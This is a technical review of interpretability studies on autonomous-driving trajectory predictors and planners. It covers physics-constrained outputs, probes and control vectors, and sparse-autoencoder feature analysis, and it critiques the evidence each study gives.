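In the DVAE, one acceleration covers the whole forecast. Many later predictors keep equations of motion but let the network set new values at every time step. *X-TRACK* (2025) outputs an acceleration and a turning rate for each step and limits both to what a car can do. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) builds learned equations for position, heading and speed into its decoder. Setting new values at each step makes the paths more flexible, but a list of accelerations has no entry that stands for "lane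 change" and is a less useful summary than a single amplitude.

*TPK* (Baden, Abouelazm and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with a rule about which neighbours should matter. The model builds on HPTR, a transformer predictor for urban traffic, and was trained on Argoverse 2, a dataset of 250,000 scenes, each with 5 seconds of observation and 6 seconds to forecast. It outputs accelerations and turning commands within fixed limits, such as ±8 m/s² for vehicle acceleration, and equations of motion convert these into paths.

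Their rule, DG-SFM, gives every neighbour an importance score. It surrounds each road user with an egg-shaped personal space that stretches in the direction of travel. A neighbour scores highly if it is inside the target's space, or if the target is moving further into the neighbour's space. A car closing in fast from behind therefore gets a high score, and a parked car that the target has already passed gets almost none. The network then mixes this score β with its own attention weight α, the share it gives to a neighbour when combining information:

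$$\alpha_{mixed} = \sigma\,\alpha + (1-\sigma)\,\beta$$

The network learns the gate σ, and an extra loss keeps the mixture close to the rule.

After 15 epochs of training each, the final model's minADE over six paths was 0.97 m, 18% higher than the 0.82 m of a retrained HPTR. With 30 epochs, the final model reached 0.90 m, but the retrained HPTR was trained for only 15. The official HPTR, with longer training and a different loss, reached 0.69 m. Almost all of the increase over the retrained HPTR comes from the equations of motion. Adding only the rule left the error at 0.82 m, while adding only the equations raised it to 1.05 m.

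None of the forecasts broke the physical limits, whereas 88% of the official HPTR's did. Part of the apparent loss of accuracy may be an artefact. About 27% of the recorded paths break the limits too, mostly because of tracking noise, with vehicle accelerations of up to 202 m/s². An unconstrained model scores better if it reproduces that noise. Even the closest feasible copies of the recorded paths differ from them by 0.21 m on average.

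Baden and colleagues also asked whether forecasts are worse when the attention departs from the rule. In an HPTR with an added interaction layer but no rule in training, the correlation between the departure and the minADE was 0.13. Training with the rule raised it to 0.23, and the researchers suggest using large departures as a warning that a forecast may be wrong. But in the final model, which also has the equations of motion, the correlation in *TPK* is only 0.12. Even at 0.23, the departure accounts for about 5% of the variance in error, which is too little for a useful warning. The researchers also calculated the correlation twice, with the original and with the mixed attention weights, and reported the stronger result.

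A weak correlation with error would not show whether the attention weights are faithful. The rule makes the weights more plausible by design, because it pushes them towards what people find sensible. In one scene, HPTR gave little weight to the car in front and a lot to one far behind, and the new model reversed this. But the rule constrains only the last encoder layer, so information about the car behind may already have reached the target's hidden state through earlier layers. Deleting that car and measuring how far the forecast moves would test this, but Baden and colleagues did not report doing so.

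## Words in Motion: speed, acceleration and direction in the hidden states of motion transformers

Equations of motion make a predictor's factors readable by restricting what it can compute. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) instead looked for readable concepts in predictors trained without such restrictions. They tested whether a linear probe could read speed, acceleration, direction of travel and type of road user from the hidden states. For each concept, they then added a matching vector to those states to see whether the forecasts changed as the concept's name suggests.

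"Words in Motion" studies three transformer predictors, Wayformer, HPTR and RedMotion, the last of which Wagner had developed with colleagues. All three output six paths per road user and represent each time step of the observed motion with a hidden state of 128 numbers. The data came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 1.1 seconds of observed motion, and from Argoverse 2, with 5 seconds.

### Sorting motion into classes

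Recorded motion comes without words attached, so Taş and Wagner sorted it into classes with fixed thresholds:

- Speed is low below 25 km/h, moderate up to 50 km/h, high above that, and "backwards" if negative.
- Acceleration depends on the distance travelled, divided by the distance the road user would have covered at its initial speed. A ratio below 0.9 means decelerating, above 1.1 accelerating, and anything in between constant.
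- Direction is straight if the heading changes by less than 15 degrees in total, and otherwise left or right. Stationary road users have their own class.
- Type is vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist.

The acceleration classes cover different ranges of acceleration in the two datasets because the observation times differ. Under a constant acceleration *a*, the ratio is 1 + aT/(2v₀), where v₀ is the initial speed and *T* the observation time. A car that starts at 10 m/s counts as accelerating above 1.8 m/s² in the Waymo data, but above only 0.4 m/s² in Argoverse 2, where the observation time is 5 seconds. This may partly explain why 52% of Argoverse 2 road users count as accelerating, compared with 23% in the Waymo data.

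### What the probes could read

The probes were trained alongside each predictor without influencing it. The table compares their accuracy with the share of the largest class, which is the accuracy of always guessing that class. The accuracies for acceleration and direction are approximate values from plots. The speed accuracies come from two copies of RedMotion, both trained with 1.1 seconds of observed motion.

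| Concept | Waymo: largest class | Waymo: probe | Argoverse 2: largest class | Argoverse 2: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 62% | 94.5% | 53% | 75.3% |
| Acceleration | 65% | 80% | 52% | 70% |
| Direction | 49% | 80% | 51% | 80% |

Taş and Wagner describe their probes' accuracy as high for all the concepts. That is fair for speed on Waymo data, and for the type of road user, where the probes were almost always right. But the acceleration probe on Waymo data beat guessing by only about 15 percentage points.

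The low score for speed on Argoverse 2 may come from the labels. In that dataset, 24% of road users are labelled as driving backwards, which is implausibly high. Since 51% are stationary, tracking noise has probably given about half of those a slightly negative speed. A probe that classified all the "backwards" cases as "low" and got everything else right would score 76%, almost exactly the real probe's score.

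These predictors receive past speed, acceleration and heading as inputs, so the probes may only have read values that the network passed on. The probed layers are also close to the input. In Wayformer, they belong to a small network that processes the motion data before any attention. In RedMotion, they belong to an encoder that receives only the target's own past motion, so they can't encode yielding or anything else that depends on other road users. Probes on the first of RedMotion's three encoder modules were about as accurate as probes on the last, as one would expect if the information was already in the input.

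Taş and Wagner report no control probes on raw inputs, untrained networks or shuffled labels, even in the appendix. Their plots show accuracy rising during training, but the probes were learning at the same time, so the probes' own learning may explain part of the rise.

### From opposite classes to control vectors

To change a concept, Taş and Wagner took hidden states from opposite classes, such as high and low speed, at the most recent time step. They subtracted one from the other in each pair and used PCA to reduce the differences to a single direction, the control vector. Wagner, in *Interpretable Representation Learning for Motion Forecasting*, a doctoral dissertation examined at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in December 2025, gives the formulas:

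$$d_i = h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}, \qquad v = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} u^\top \mathrm{cov}(d)\, u, \qquad h' = h + \tau v$$

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the paired hidden states, and τ sets the strength of the change. While the predictor runs, the method adds τv to the hidden states of all observed time steps. The four vectors point from low to high speed, from decelerating to accelerating, from left to right, and from pedestrian to vehicle.

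This works well for speed on Waymo data. Taş and Wagner varied τ and measured the change in forecast speed between −50% and +50%. The relationship was nearly linear (R² = 0.969). In one scene, RedMotion forecast that a car would turn right. Editing the hidden state strongly towards high speed made the forecast faster and changed the route to a different one that also followed the lanes. The later layers therefore seem to treat the edited state as that of a faster car while still using the map.

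The speed vector therefore passes the test for an effect. The paper does not compare this effect with that of simply raising the past speeds in the input, which might produce the same forecasts.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) points out that the PCA step returns the direction in which the differences vary most, which need not be the direction that separates the classes. Suppose each fast car's hidden state exceeds its slow partner's by 5 in the first coordinate and differs by +3 or −3, equally often, in the second. The average difference is (5, 0), which correctly identifies the first coordinate as speed, but PCA returns the second coordinate because the first never varies.

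In practice, the gap between a fast car and a slow one varies, which may be why PCA finds a usable speed direction. This is more doubtful for acceleration and type of road user.

### Neural collapse as a measure of interpretability

Taş and Wagner also propose a general measure of interpretability based on neural collapse, a phenomenon in which a classifier's hidden states contract towards their class averages late in training, while the averages spread out evenly. Nobody trains a trajectory predictor to recognise "low speed", so if its hidden states formed tight clusters by speed class, that would suggest that the network itself uses such categories.

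Their main evidence for collapse is the accuracy of the probes, but a linear probe doesn't need clusters. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state simply equals the speed *s* in km/h, spread evenly from 0 to 100. A linear probe could compute these scores and choose the highest:

$$\text{low: } 0, \qquad \text{moderate: } s - 25, \qquad \text{high: } 2s - 75$$

The probe would classify every speed correctly even though the speeds form no clusters, because the moderate score rises above the low one at 25 km/h and the high score rises above the moderate one at 50 km/h.

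The other measure in the paper, class-distance normalized variance (CDNV), is closer to the definition. For two classes with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², it is

$$\mathrm{CDNV} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2}$$

Complete collapse gives a CDNV of zero. RedMotion's CDNV was 0.95 on Waymo data, so the states varied about as much within a class as the classes differed from each other. It was 2.46 on Argoverse 2, and neither value is close to collapse. In the example with evenly spread speeds, the low and moderate classes have a CDNV of 0.08 without any clustering.

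Taş and Wagner argue that precise control vectors require well-separated classes. They support this with the two copies of RedMotion trained on the same trajectory lengths, to which Wagner later added the CDNV:

| Training data | Speed probe accuracy | CDNV | R² of the speed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 0.945 | 0.95 | 0.969 |
| Argoverse 2 | 0.753 | 2.46 | 0.275 |

The contrast is large, but the two models differ in more than how well their classes separate. On Argoverse 2, the low and high speed classes didn't give good results, so the researchers built the vector from the low and moderate classes. Even then, it could slow the forecasts by at most 3%. The lower probe accuracy may also be due to the noisy "backwards" labels, which aren't used to build the vector. The paper suggests that the CDNV is higher on Argoverse 2 because of the longer observed motion, but that can't be the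 reason if the dissertation correctly lists the value as coming from the copy with matched lengths.

Separation is not enough for good control. The first and last modules of RedMotion had similar probe accuracy on Waymo data, but a speed vector built with a sparse autoencoder had an R² of only 0.654 in the first module, compared with 0.984 in the last.

### A sparse autoencoder no larger than the hidden state

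Taş and Wagner used an SAE to refine the control vectors, not to find dictionary entries to name. They encoded the hidden states of opposite classes, applied PCA to the differences between the sparse codes, and decoded the result into a new control vector of 128 numbers. The predictor then runs without the SAE, and adding the vector takes about 1 ms of the 50 ms needed to compute a forecast.

Words in Motion tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with dictionaries of between 16 and 512 entries. The best had 128 entries, which equals the number of dimensions in the hidden state, although SAE dictionaries are usually several times larger than that. It gave an R² of 0.984 for the speed vector, while the 512-entry dictionary gave 0.974, barely more than the 0.969 without an SAE.

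Taş and Wagner take the improvement as a sign that the sparse codes "capture more distinct features". R² is poorly suited to showing this because they measured it against a reference line on which τ = 10 means 10% faster, so multiplying a vector by a constant changes its R². A Koopman autoencoder they also tested produced an almost perfectly straight response but an R² of −0.057, because its useful values of τ were about 100 times smaller. The correlation between τ and the change in speed doesn't depend on the vector's scale, and the SAE raised it only from 0.988 to 0.993.

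We also can't tell from a more linear response to the speed vector whether speed has become more distinct from acceleration. We have to compare the speed and acceleration vectors to find that out.

### Three names for nearly one direction

Taş and Wagner report the angles between their control vectors, both for plain PCA and for the SAE with 128 entries:

| Pair of vectors | Plain PCA | With SAE |
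|---|---|---|
| Speed and acceleration | 11.5° | 9.5° |
| Speed and type of road user | 10.9° | 7.8° |
| Acceleration and type of road user | 6.8° | 7.0° |
| Speed and direction | 122.6° | 120.6° |
| Acceleration and direction | 126.8° | 122.9° |
| Type of road user and direction | 128.7° | 125.8° |

The vectors for speed, acceleration and type point in nearly the same direction. They are only 7 to 12 degrees apart (a cosine of at least 0.98), while two random directions in a space of 128 dimensions are usually 80 to 100 degrees apart. Pushing a hidden state along the speed vector therefore moves it at least 98% as far along the other two.

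The researchers expected this similarity because higher speed and positive acceleration both lead to faster motion, and vehicles move faster than pedestrians. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that "faster" would be a better name for all three vectors. The vectors for acceleration and type fail the test of specificity, because they change speed about as much as they change the concept they are named after.

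The hidden states themselves must contain more than this one direction. A probe could tell pedestrians from vehicles almost without error on Waymo data, where 28% of road users are stationary, and speed can't separate a waiting pedestrian from a parked car. The overlap may therefore come from the PCA step. If the pairs are matched at random, the covariance of their differences is

$$\mathrm{cov}(h^{+} - h^{-}) = \mathrm{cov}(h^{+}) + \mathrm{cov}(h^{-})$$

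This formula no longer contains the average difference between the two classes, which is what the name refers to, but only the variation within each class. Accelerating and decelerating vehicles both travel at many different speeds. If speed is the main way in which hidden states vary, PCA will return roughly the speed direction for acceleration, and also for the contrast between pedestrians and vehicles. One could check this by using the average difference instead of PCA, or by shuffling the labels. If shuffled labels gave the same vector, "acceleration" would not be an informative name for it.

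The SAE did not separate the three concepts either. It brought two of the three pairs of vectors closer together and left the third almost unchanged. Part of this may be an artefact, since the method adds the SAE decoder's constant offset to every vector, which pulls them all towards a common direction. That offset should cancel in a difference between two decoded states. The concept labels also match poorly between the two methods. The speed vector from one method is 19.7 degrees from the other method's speed vector and 19.2 degrees from its acceleration vector. Wagner's dissertation repeats the claim about distinct features but omits the angles.

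Even "speed" may be too broad a name. On Waymo data, vectors that contrasted low speed with moderate or high speed worked well. For the vector that contrasted moderate with high speed, the correlation between τ and the change in speed fell to 0.355. If the hidden state had one direction for speed across the whole range, that contrast should have found it too. The low-speed class contains nearly all pedestrians and everyone who is standing still, so the successful vectors may partly represent the difference between standing or walking and driving.

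### Turning right and slowing down

The direction vector differs from the other three but isn't independent of them. It is at an angle of 122.6 degrees to the speed vector (a cosine of −0.54), so pushing a hidden state from left to right also pushes it towards lower speed.

In the paper's appendix, Taş and Wagner applied the vector to a car turning left in Argoverse 2. A push to the left raised the car's forecast speed, and a strong push to the right made the car stop. They suggest that drivers accelerate as they leave a curve, and that the push to the right cancelled the observed left turn, so the car seemed to have been stationary. The angle may explain both effects more simply, if it is similar in the model for that dataset. Either way, a reader couldn't tell from the name "direction" that a push to the right would make the car stop.

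A similar side effect may occur with pedestrians. Wagner shows a scene in which a strong push towards higher speed (τ = 100) produced an unrealistic path for a pedestrian, and suggests that the model has learned an upper limit on walking speed. But the same push also moves the hidden state from "pedestrian" towards "vehicle", which may be why the path is unrealistic.

In the dissertation, Wagner also varied τ between −200 and 200 and measured how winding the forecasts became, using a score that is about 1.6 for a U-turn. At −200, pedestrian forecasts scored above 2, which Wagner considers probably unrealistic. However, the recorded pedestrian paths average 1.87, so the score doesn't separate realistic from unrealistic paths very well. Wagner recommends checking the forecasts whenever someone edits the hidden states.

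### Forecasts for artificially slowed traffic

Taş and Wagner also used the speed vector to correct forecasts for traffic that is slower than the training data. To simulate this, they took the first half of each recorded future in the Waymo validation data and stretched it over the full 8 seconds, which halves the speed. They then ran an unchanged RedMotion with different values of τ:

| τ | minADE | Share of forecasts that missed |
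|---|---|---|
| No control vector | 3.271 m | 58.0% |
| −30 | 1.685 m | 22.4% |
| −50 | 1.174 m | 23.6% |
| −70 | 1.808 m | 30.2% |

Setting τ = −50 reduced the error by 64% without retraining. This confirms that the vector changes speed across many scenes and largely preserves the shape of the paths, since distorted paths would not have fitted the recordings so well.

As a correction for slower drivers, the result is less impressive. The researchers knew that they had halved the speeds and chose τ to match. They could also have stretched the forecasts in the same way as the recordings. If y(t) is the original path and ŷ(t) the original forecast, the error at time *t* would then be

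$$\lVert \hat y(t/2) - y(t/2) \rVert$$

This error, averaged over 8 seconds, equals RedMotion's ordinary error over the first 4 seconds, so stretching would correct the speed without access to hidden states.

The test also differs from real slow traffic because only the futures were slower. A car observed at 50 km/h suddenly continues at 25 km/h. Real slow drivers would already have been slow during the observed 1.1 seconds, so the predictor could have taken that into account.

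### Steering with paths instead of vectors

Wagner acknowledges that the control vectors cover only classes of past motion, and suggests intent and compliance with traffic rules as possible next targets. The dissertation also describes a way to intervene without naming a hidden direction. A newer predictor, RetroMotion, first forecasts each road user's path separately, then feeds these paths back into the network to produce joint forecasts for pairs of road users. Because the intermediate paths are in metres, a researcher can edit them directly.

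Wagner replaced these separate forecasts with crude left or right turns that ignored the road, and compared them with the joint forecasts that followed. The test used Argoverse 2 data:

| Instruction | Crude turns that stay on the road | Joint forecasts that stay on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 64% | 85% |
| Turn right | 76% | 91% |

The joint forecasts also overlapped less often with other road users. In one scene, a car had no road to its left, and the joint forecast reversed the instruction. The later layers adapt the edited paths to the map. But these figures don't show how often the forecasts still turned as instructed, because a model unaffected by the instructions could also stay on the road.

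The edited paths are easier to interpret than a control vector because everyone can see what the edit is meant to do, but they can still influence the forecasts in unrealistic ways. Wagner warns that if a model of this kind forecasts that the car behind will brake, this may cause it to forecast that the car in front will brake too.

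## Sparse autoencoders in Wayformer and in two driving planners

Taş and Wagner chose their concepts first and then looked for them in the hidden states. In two studies, Franz Motzkus, a researcher at the automotive supplier AUMOVIO, and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without a list of concepts and then tried to name the features it had learned. The first study, from 2025, examined a small version of the predictor Wayformer. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, July 2026) examined two end-to-end planners, GTRS and iPad.

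### The Wayformer dictionary and its cost

The Wayformer in the 2025 study has half the layers and half the hidden size of the original, because the full-sized model tends to overfit. Motzkus and colleagues trained it on nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo data and Shifts, another public driving dataset. They placed the SAE between the encoder and the decoder, where it takes the scene embedding as input. The dictionary has 49,152 features, four for every number in the embedding, and at most 128 can be active in any one scene.

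Only 26,999 features ever fired, leaving 45% of the dictionary unused. The researchers chose this dictionary size because unused features had begun to appear, which they took as a sign that the dictionary was large enough. But features can also go unused when training goes badly, as Gao and colleagues found with language models, so the unused features are weak evidence that Wayformer has no further concepts to find.

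Replacing the embedding with the SAE's reconstruction moved the forecasts by 0.26 m on average, about a fifth of the model's average error of 1.35 m. This figure may understate the change, because it compares the original model's most probable path with the closest new path, whatever that path's probability. Suppose Wayformer gave a 60% probability to going straight and 40% to turning left. If the SAE swapped these probabilities but left both paths unchanged, the reported shift would be zero, although the most probable forecast would now be a left turn.

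### Naming features from the scenes that activate them most

The researchers named each feature in the usual way, from the scenes in which it was most active. A vision model can suggest labels for photographs, but the researchers had no such model for traffic drawn from above, so people had to do all the naming.

| Feature | Scenes that activate it most | Proposed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 6958 | The ego vehicle turns left in every scene shown | Left turn |
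| 7828 | The car bears slightly right to stay in its lane | Possibly a slight right turn |
| 21952 | Many cars, with pedestrians on the pavement | Possibly dense traffic |
| 23899 | A single scenario | None; a sign of overfitting |

The problem with feature 23899 also occurs in robotics. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of robot-control models that classed at most one SAE feature in ten as general. Most of the others fired only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this depends on how researchers train the SAE. The earlier study averaged all the parts of a camera frame into one vector. Ahmed and colleagues trained an SAE on each part separately and found many features whose names held up in new episodes. The Wayformer SAE also reads a whole scene as one vector, which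 may favour features tied to particular scenes.

Even when the scenes that activate a feature look alike, they are a weak basis for naming it. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested this on SAEs trained on image-recognition models. A language model described each feature after seeing the images that activated it most, then used the description to decide which of two new, similar images activated the feature more strongly. It was right 59–74% of the time, depending on the dataset and model, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 68–77% when it could compare the new images directly with examples of both high and low activation.

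Motzkus and colleagues show only scenes with high activation, so a reader can't tell whether feature 6958 also fires when a car goes straight on or slows down at a junction.

The researchers also grouped features by how strongly their activations correlate, so an inspector can start with a coarse group, such as features for turning, and work down to single features. Most features correlated with only a few others, which the researchers take as clear evidence that the SAE has separated the concepts. But correlations would also be low if the SAE had split one concept into fragments. With at most 128 of 26,999 features active at a time, the average feature fires in no more than 0.5% of scenes. Suppose one feature fires for left turns at one set of junctions and another for left turns at a different set, each in 0.5% of scenes. They never fire together, so the correlation between their on-off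 patterns is about −0.005, almost the same as for two unrelated features.

### How to check "left turn" without explanations as labels

Motzkus and colleagues acknowledge that they can't benchmark their concept names thoroughly because of "missing ground truth explanations" and a lack of detailed concept labels. Someone would have to define and label a concept such as dense traffic with pedestrians on the pavement. But a program can identify left turns from the recorded path, much as Taş and Wagner sorted observed motion by its change in heading.

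With such labels, two numbers would test how well the name fits. If *F* is the set of scenes in which the feature fires and *C* is the set of left turns, these are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap C|}{|C|}$$

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that are left turns, and recall is the share of left turns in which it fires. Ahmed and colleagues set a minimum for both and keep a name only if it also passes, with at least 90% precision, in episodes they didn't use to choose it. Feature 6958 might have high precision but low recall, since Motzkus and colleagues expect several features to encode left turns. "Some left turns" would then be a more accurate name, and a monitor that relied on this feature alone would miss the other left turns.

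### Raising feature 6958

The researchers tested the name "left turn" more directly by increasing the activation of feature 6958 and passing the altered reconstruction to the decoder. In the random scenes they show, the predicted paths shifted towards a left turn. Across the dataset, changing this feature moved the forecasts much further than changing the comparison features did.

The dataset-wide comparison uses minADE, which doesn't distinguish left from right, so the evidence for the direction comes only from the pictured scenes. Measuring the average change in heading would have tested it across the whole dataset. The pictures are still useful because an accurately named feature can have the opposite effect to the one its name suggests. In the robot-control model π0.5, Ahmed and colleagues found a feature that was active when the arm was about to move in a particular direction. Raising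 it reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, whereas raising random features gave 48%. They attribute the reversal to how π0.5 encodes its decisions rather than to a wrong name.

Motzkus and colleagues write that the tendency to turn left does not depend on the scenario, but they don't report how often the altered paths stay on the road. This matters for naming the feature, because if raising it produces left turns where there is no road on the left, the feature acts more like a steering command than a representation of a manoeuvre that fits the map. When Taş and Wagner raised the speed of a forecast in RedMotion, by contrast, the new path still followed the lanes.

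The researchers also warn that an attacker might find changes to the input that activate such a feature. They changed the feature inside the network and did not attempt an attack through the inputs, so we don't know how difficult one would be.

### Two planners that score candidate paths

The planners GTRS and iPad both score many candidate paths for their own vehicle and select the best. GTRS (Li, Yao and colleagues, *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning*, 2025) scores a fixed list of 8,192 paths and another 100 that it generates for the current scene. iPad (Guo, Wu and colleagues, *iPad*, 2025) starts with 64 candidates and refines them four times using the camera images.

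Both planners learn to predict scores from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. NAVSIM simulates a candidate path for a few seconds while the other road users follow their recorded tracks. Guo and colleagues give the formula for its original score:

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}$$

NC measures whether the vehicle avoids at-fault collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. EP measures progress along the route, TTC measures whether the vehicle keeps enough time to avoid a collision, and C measures comfort. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, a path that leaves the road scores zero however much progress it makes. A newer version, EPDMS, also multiplies by scores for driving in the right direction and obeying traffic lights, according to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*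 (2026).

The iPad planner predicts only the overall score, while GTRS has a separate output layer, or head, for each part of that score. Researchers can therefore ask which features influence GTRS's predictions about collisions or traffic lights.

Motzkus and Bernhard placed their SAEs just before the scoring stage, where the planner has one hidden state for each candidate path. A feature can therefore be active for one candidate and inactive for another in the same scene. It may represent something in the scene, such as a car ahead, or how the scene relates to a candidate path, such as a car in the way of that path. Naming a feature requires looking at the candidate path as well as the camera image.

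### Larger dictionaries spread speed over more features

Before naming any features, the researchers compared several SAEs on GTRS, a planner that receives its own vehicle's speed, acceleration and driving command (left, straight or right). They expected a good dictionary to have separate features for these variables. To measure this, they used ego correlation, which takes each variable's strongest absolute correlation with any single feature and averages these values over the variables. A second score, ego probing, measures how well linear probes can recover the same variables from all the features together, minus a penalty if a probe can identify which recorded drive a scene came from. The table covers the TopK SAEs, and the last column gives the planner's EPDMS with the SAE inserted. Without an SAE, the planner scored 0.524.

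| Features | Active at once | Explained variance | Ego correlation | Ego probing | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.418 |
| 256 | 64 | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.552 |

Increasing the dictionary from 256 to 1,024 features, with 128 active, reduced the ego correlation from 0.85 to 0.76 but hardly changed the probing score. The larger dictionary therefore still encoded the information, but single features correlated with it less closely. Motzkus and Bernhard conclude that larger dictionaries spread the information over more features. The drop is more convincing because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a well-correlated feature by chance, which should have raised the ego correlation.

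This makes features harder to name. In the larger dictionary, several features might each partly represent speed, and deleting one of them could leave the planner with most of the speed information. But a smaller dictionary doesn't always help, because the SAEs with 64 and 128 features also had lower ego correlations than the one with 256.

The researchers chose the version with 256 features, of which 64 (25%) are active at once, compared with 0.3% in the Wayformer study. They recommend using a hidden state of about 256 numbers, so the dictionary of features may be no larger than the hidden state. The usual argument that SAEs separate overlapping concepts depends on a large dictionary with few active features, so it offers little support for this SAE.

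The high explained variance doesn't show that the features are meaningful either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some of them much rarer than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which both of Motzkus's studies used, recovered 43%.

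Korznikov and colleagues then compared trained SAEs on real language models with versions whose dictionary directions had to stay close to random starting values. The constrained versions scored about as well as the trained SAEs on standard tests of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). Neither of Motzkus's studies includes this kind of random baseline. We also don't know how closely single coordinates of GTRS's original hidden state already followed speed.

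*Driving the Wrong Way* also tried a design that builds dictionary entries from averages of similar recorded examples. With 1,024 features, its EPDMS was only 0.151 and its ego probing score 0.44. The researchers suspect that it memorised particular drives, because NAVSIM contains many moments from the same drive and some places appear on several dates. Wayformer's feature 23899 had a similar problem.

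### Features that are active but not used

To find out which features mattered for a chosen path, Motzkus and Bernhard used relevance propagation. It starts with the path's score and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the values that produced it. At the SAE layer, the share of feature *i* is

$$R_i = \frac{z_i w_i}{\sum_j z_j w_j}\, R_{out}$$

where z_i is the feature's activation, w_i is its weight in the next step, and R_out is the relevance arriving from that step. The shares add up to R_out.

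For an invented example, suppose that three features are active and R_out is 0.8:

| Feature | Activation | Weight | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear lane | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Left turn possible | 2 | −0.05 | −0.1 |

"Wet road" is by far the most active feature, but this score doesn't depend on it. "Clear lane" is the least active but contributes more than the total score, while "left turn possible" lowers the score slightly. A list of the most active features would therefore explain the planner's choice poorly.

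In a real scene, the most active features also differed from the most relevant ones. Feature 162, which the researchers associate with yellow road markings at left turns, was highly active, but its relevance for the chosen path was negative. They think the feature indicates that the car could turn left, which counts against a path going straight. To test this, one could remove feature 162 and check whether the straight path's score rises.

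Relevance can also be traced from one feature back to the camera image by setting the relevance of all other features to zero. This produces a heat map of the pixels that the feature used. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that these maps can be misleading. A feature may represent lighting or weather, which has no particular location, or respond to the vehicle's speed instead of the image. In GTRS, the image-processing layers also tend to produce high relevance in the centre of the image, which can hide the actual signal.

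The researchers' interpretation of features 191 and 170 needs more support. Both features highlight the car ahead, one on the left of the input image and the other on the right. The researchers say that the two halves of the image show different moments, and suggest that the features distinguish the car's earlier position from its later one. But according to Li and colleagues, GTRS joins a front view with parts of the front-left and front-right views. Unless this study's version uses a different input, the two features would distinguish positions in space, not time.

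### From features to scoring heads

Relevance propagation explains the score of one candidate path. To find out how features affect each of GTRS's heads across many scenes, the researchers used a procedure called circuit analysis. It has three main steps:

1. Attribution patching estimates the influence of every feature on every head.
2. Activation patching measures the influence of the most promising features exactly.
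3. Pruning keeps a link only if its measured influence exceeds a set fraction of the strongest influence on that head.

For head *h* and feature *i*, attribution patching computes

$$\alpha_{h,i} = \frac{\partial f_h(z)}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar z_i)$$

where f_h is the head's output and z̄_i is the feature's average activation. The slope indicates how much the output changes per unit, and the bracket is the feature's distance from its average. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the features at once.

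Activation patching replaces the feature with its average, runs the head again and records the actual change:

$$I^{act}_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\,|f_h(z) - f_h(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar z_i)})|\,\big]$$

The exact measurement is slower because it needs a separate run for each feature, so the researchers apply it only to the features that rank highest in the estimate.

The estimate can miss important features when a head's output is close to its maximum. Suppose the output is 1/(1 + e^(−4z)), the feature's value z is 2 and its average is 0. The output is 0.9997, where the curve is so flat that the estimated influence is 0.003, but replacing the feature with its average reduces the output to 0.5. Such a feature could fail the initial screening and never reach the exact test. This may matter for the traffic-light head, since the planner's actual traffic-light score is nearly always 1.

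The sign of an influence can also mislead, because a feature with a negative influence may raise a score in almost as many scenes as it lowers it. Motzkus and Bernhard average the absolute value of α over the data, then give the result the sign of α's ordinary average. If a feature raises a score by 0.1 in 49 scenes and lowers it by 0.1 in 51, its ordinary average is −0.002, but its reported influence is −0.1.

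### A car ahead and the traffic-light score

The researchers also grouped features with similar activations and examined the scenes that activated each group most. One group was active at junctions and lane markings, another when the vehicle was following traffic, and another on straight roads. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

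In a circuit analysis of GTRS, the "car ahead" features influenced every scoring head, not just those for collisions. Some of this makes sense, because a car ahead limits progress and may also show where it is safe to drive. The pruning step also contributes to the result, because it compares each link only with the strongest link to the same head. If it runs on these features alone, every head that responds to any of them keeps at least one link, however weak.

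A better test of the name compared candidate paths. These features influenced the collision and time-to-collision heads much more strongly for paths that would probably hit the car ahead, as one would expect if the features represent a car in the way.

Feature 58 from this group also influenced the traffic-light head. Motzkus and Bernhard conclude that GTRS has learned a correlation between having a car close ahead and being near a junction or traffic light. If so, the traffic-light head's output would depend partly on other cars.

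This is plausible, but the circuit alone doesn't show that it causes mistakes. A stationary car can be good evidence of a red light when the light itself is hard to see. The harmful case would be a planner that ignores a clearly visible red light because there is no car in front. One could test for this by changing only the light or only the car and comparing the scores. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) makes edits of this kind to a different planner's camera images.

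The traffic-light head is also hard to interpret because it predicts the absence of a violation. It gives the highest score when there is no traffic light, so the highest-scoring scenes reveal little about how it recognises one. The researchers therefore recommend looking at the lowest-scoring scenes. They also suggest that future planners predict violations directly, so that a strong response means the planner has detected something.

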